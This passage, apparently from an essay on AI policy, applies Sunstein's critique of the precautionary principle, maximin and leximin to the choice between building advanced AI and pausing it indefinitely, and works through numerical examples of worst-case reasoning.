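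Sunstein (2003) raises a related problem about precaution in general. A strong version of the precautionary principle requires regulating an activity even when nobody can show that it is likely to cause significant harm. Sunstein calls this version "literally paralyzing" because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between.

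Maximin is less vulnerable because it compares the dangers instead of forbidding all of them, but it can still mislead. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* identifies three situations in which eliminating the worst case causes serious problems: when it imposes high risks and costs, when it gives up very large benefits, and when it creates new risks of unknown probability. An indefinite pause could involve all three. It might require harsh enforcement, it would give up or delay the medical advances that Bostrom hopes for, and nobody knows how likely it is to end in tyranny or a secret AI project. Building AI could also create dangers of unknown probability, including when people use it to prevent pandemics or wars.

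As Sunstein explains, Rawls thought maximin was most reasonable when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the rejected options hardly acceptable. People may lack reliable probabilities for building and pausing, but the other conditions fit poorly. Many people care a lot about what advanced AI could achieve. More importantly, if extinction is credible under both options, neither guarantees an acceptable minimum. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing second-worst outcomes, but this doesn't make the minimum acceptable.

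Trying to eliminate every worst case could also use up the resources needed for other dangers. Sunstein imagines a society facing many potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, and others that are less severe but may have a 90% chance of happening. If it uses all its resources to prevent even one potential catastrophe, it may have none left for the nearly certain dangers. Governments that put most of their diplomatic effort into enforcing a pause might likewise neglect pandemics or nuclear disarmament.

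Sunstein's *Maximin* argues that the maximin rule is generally a bad idea for regulation, but can be attractive when nobody can assign probabilities or when extreme outcomes are more likely than usual. Even then, Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one policy has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, while another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. The rule picks the first policy. Sunstein thinks that makes sense if the one-point difference between the worst outcomes is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and the five-point difference between the best outcomes is large.

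The same questions apply to the second-worst outcomes of building and pausing. Leximin ranks a police state above a purge whether the chooser thinks the purge is far worse or can barely decide between the two, though in the second case the difference matters little to them. To tell these cases apart, the chooser needs at least a rough idea of how much worse one catastrophe is than the other, which leximin was supposed to make unnecessary.
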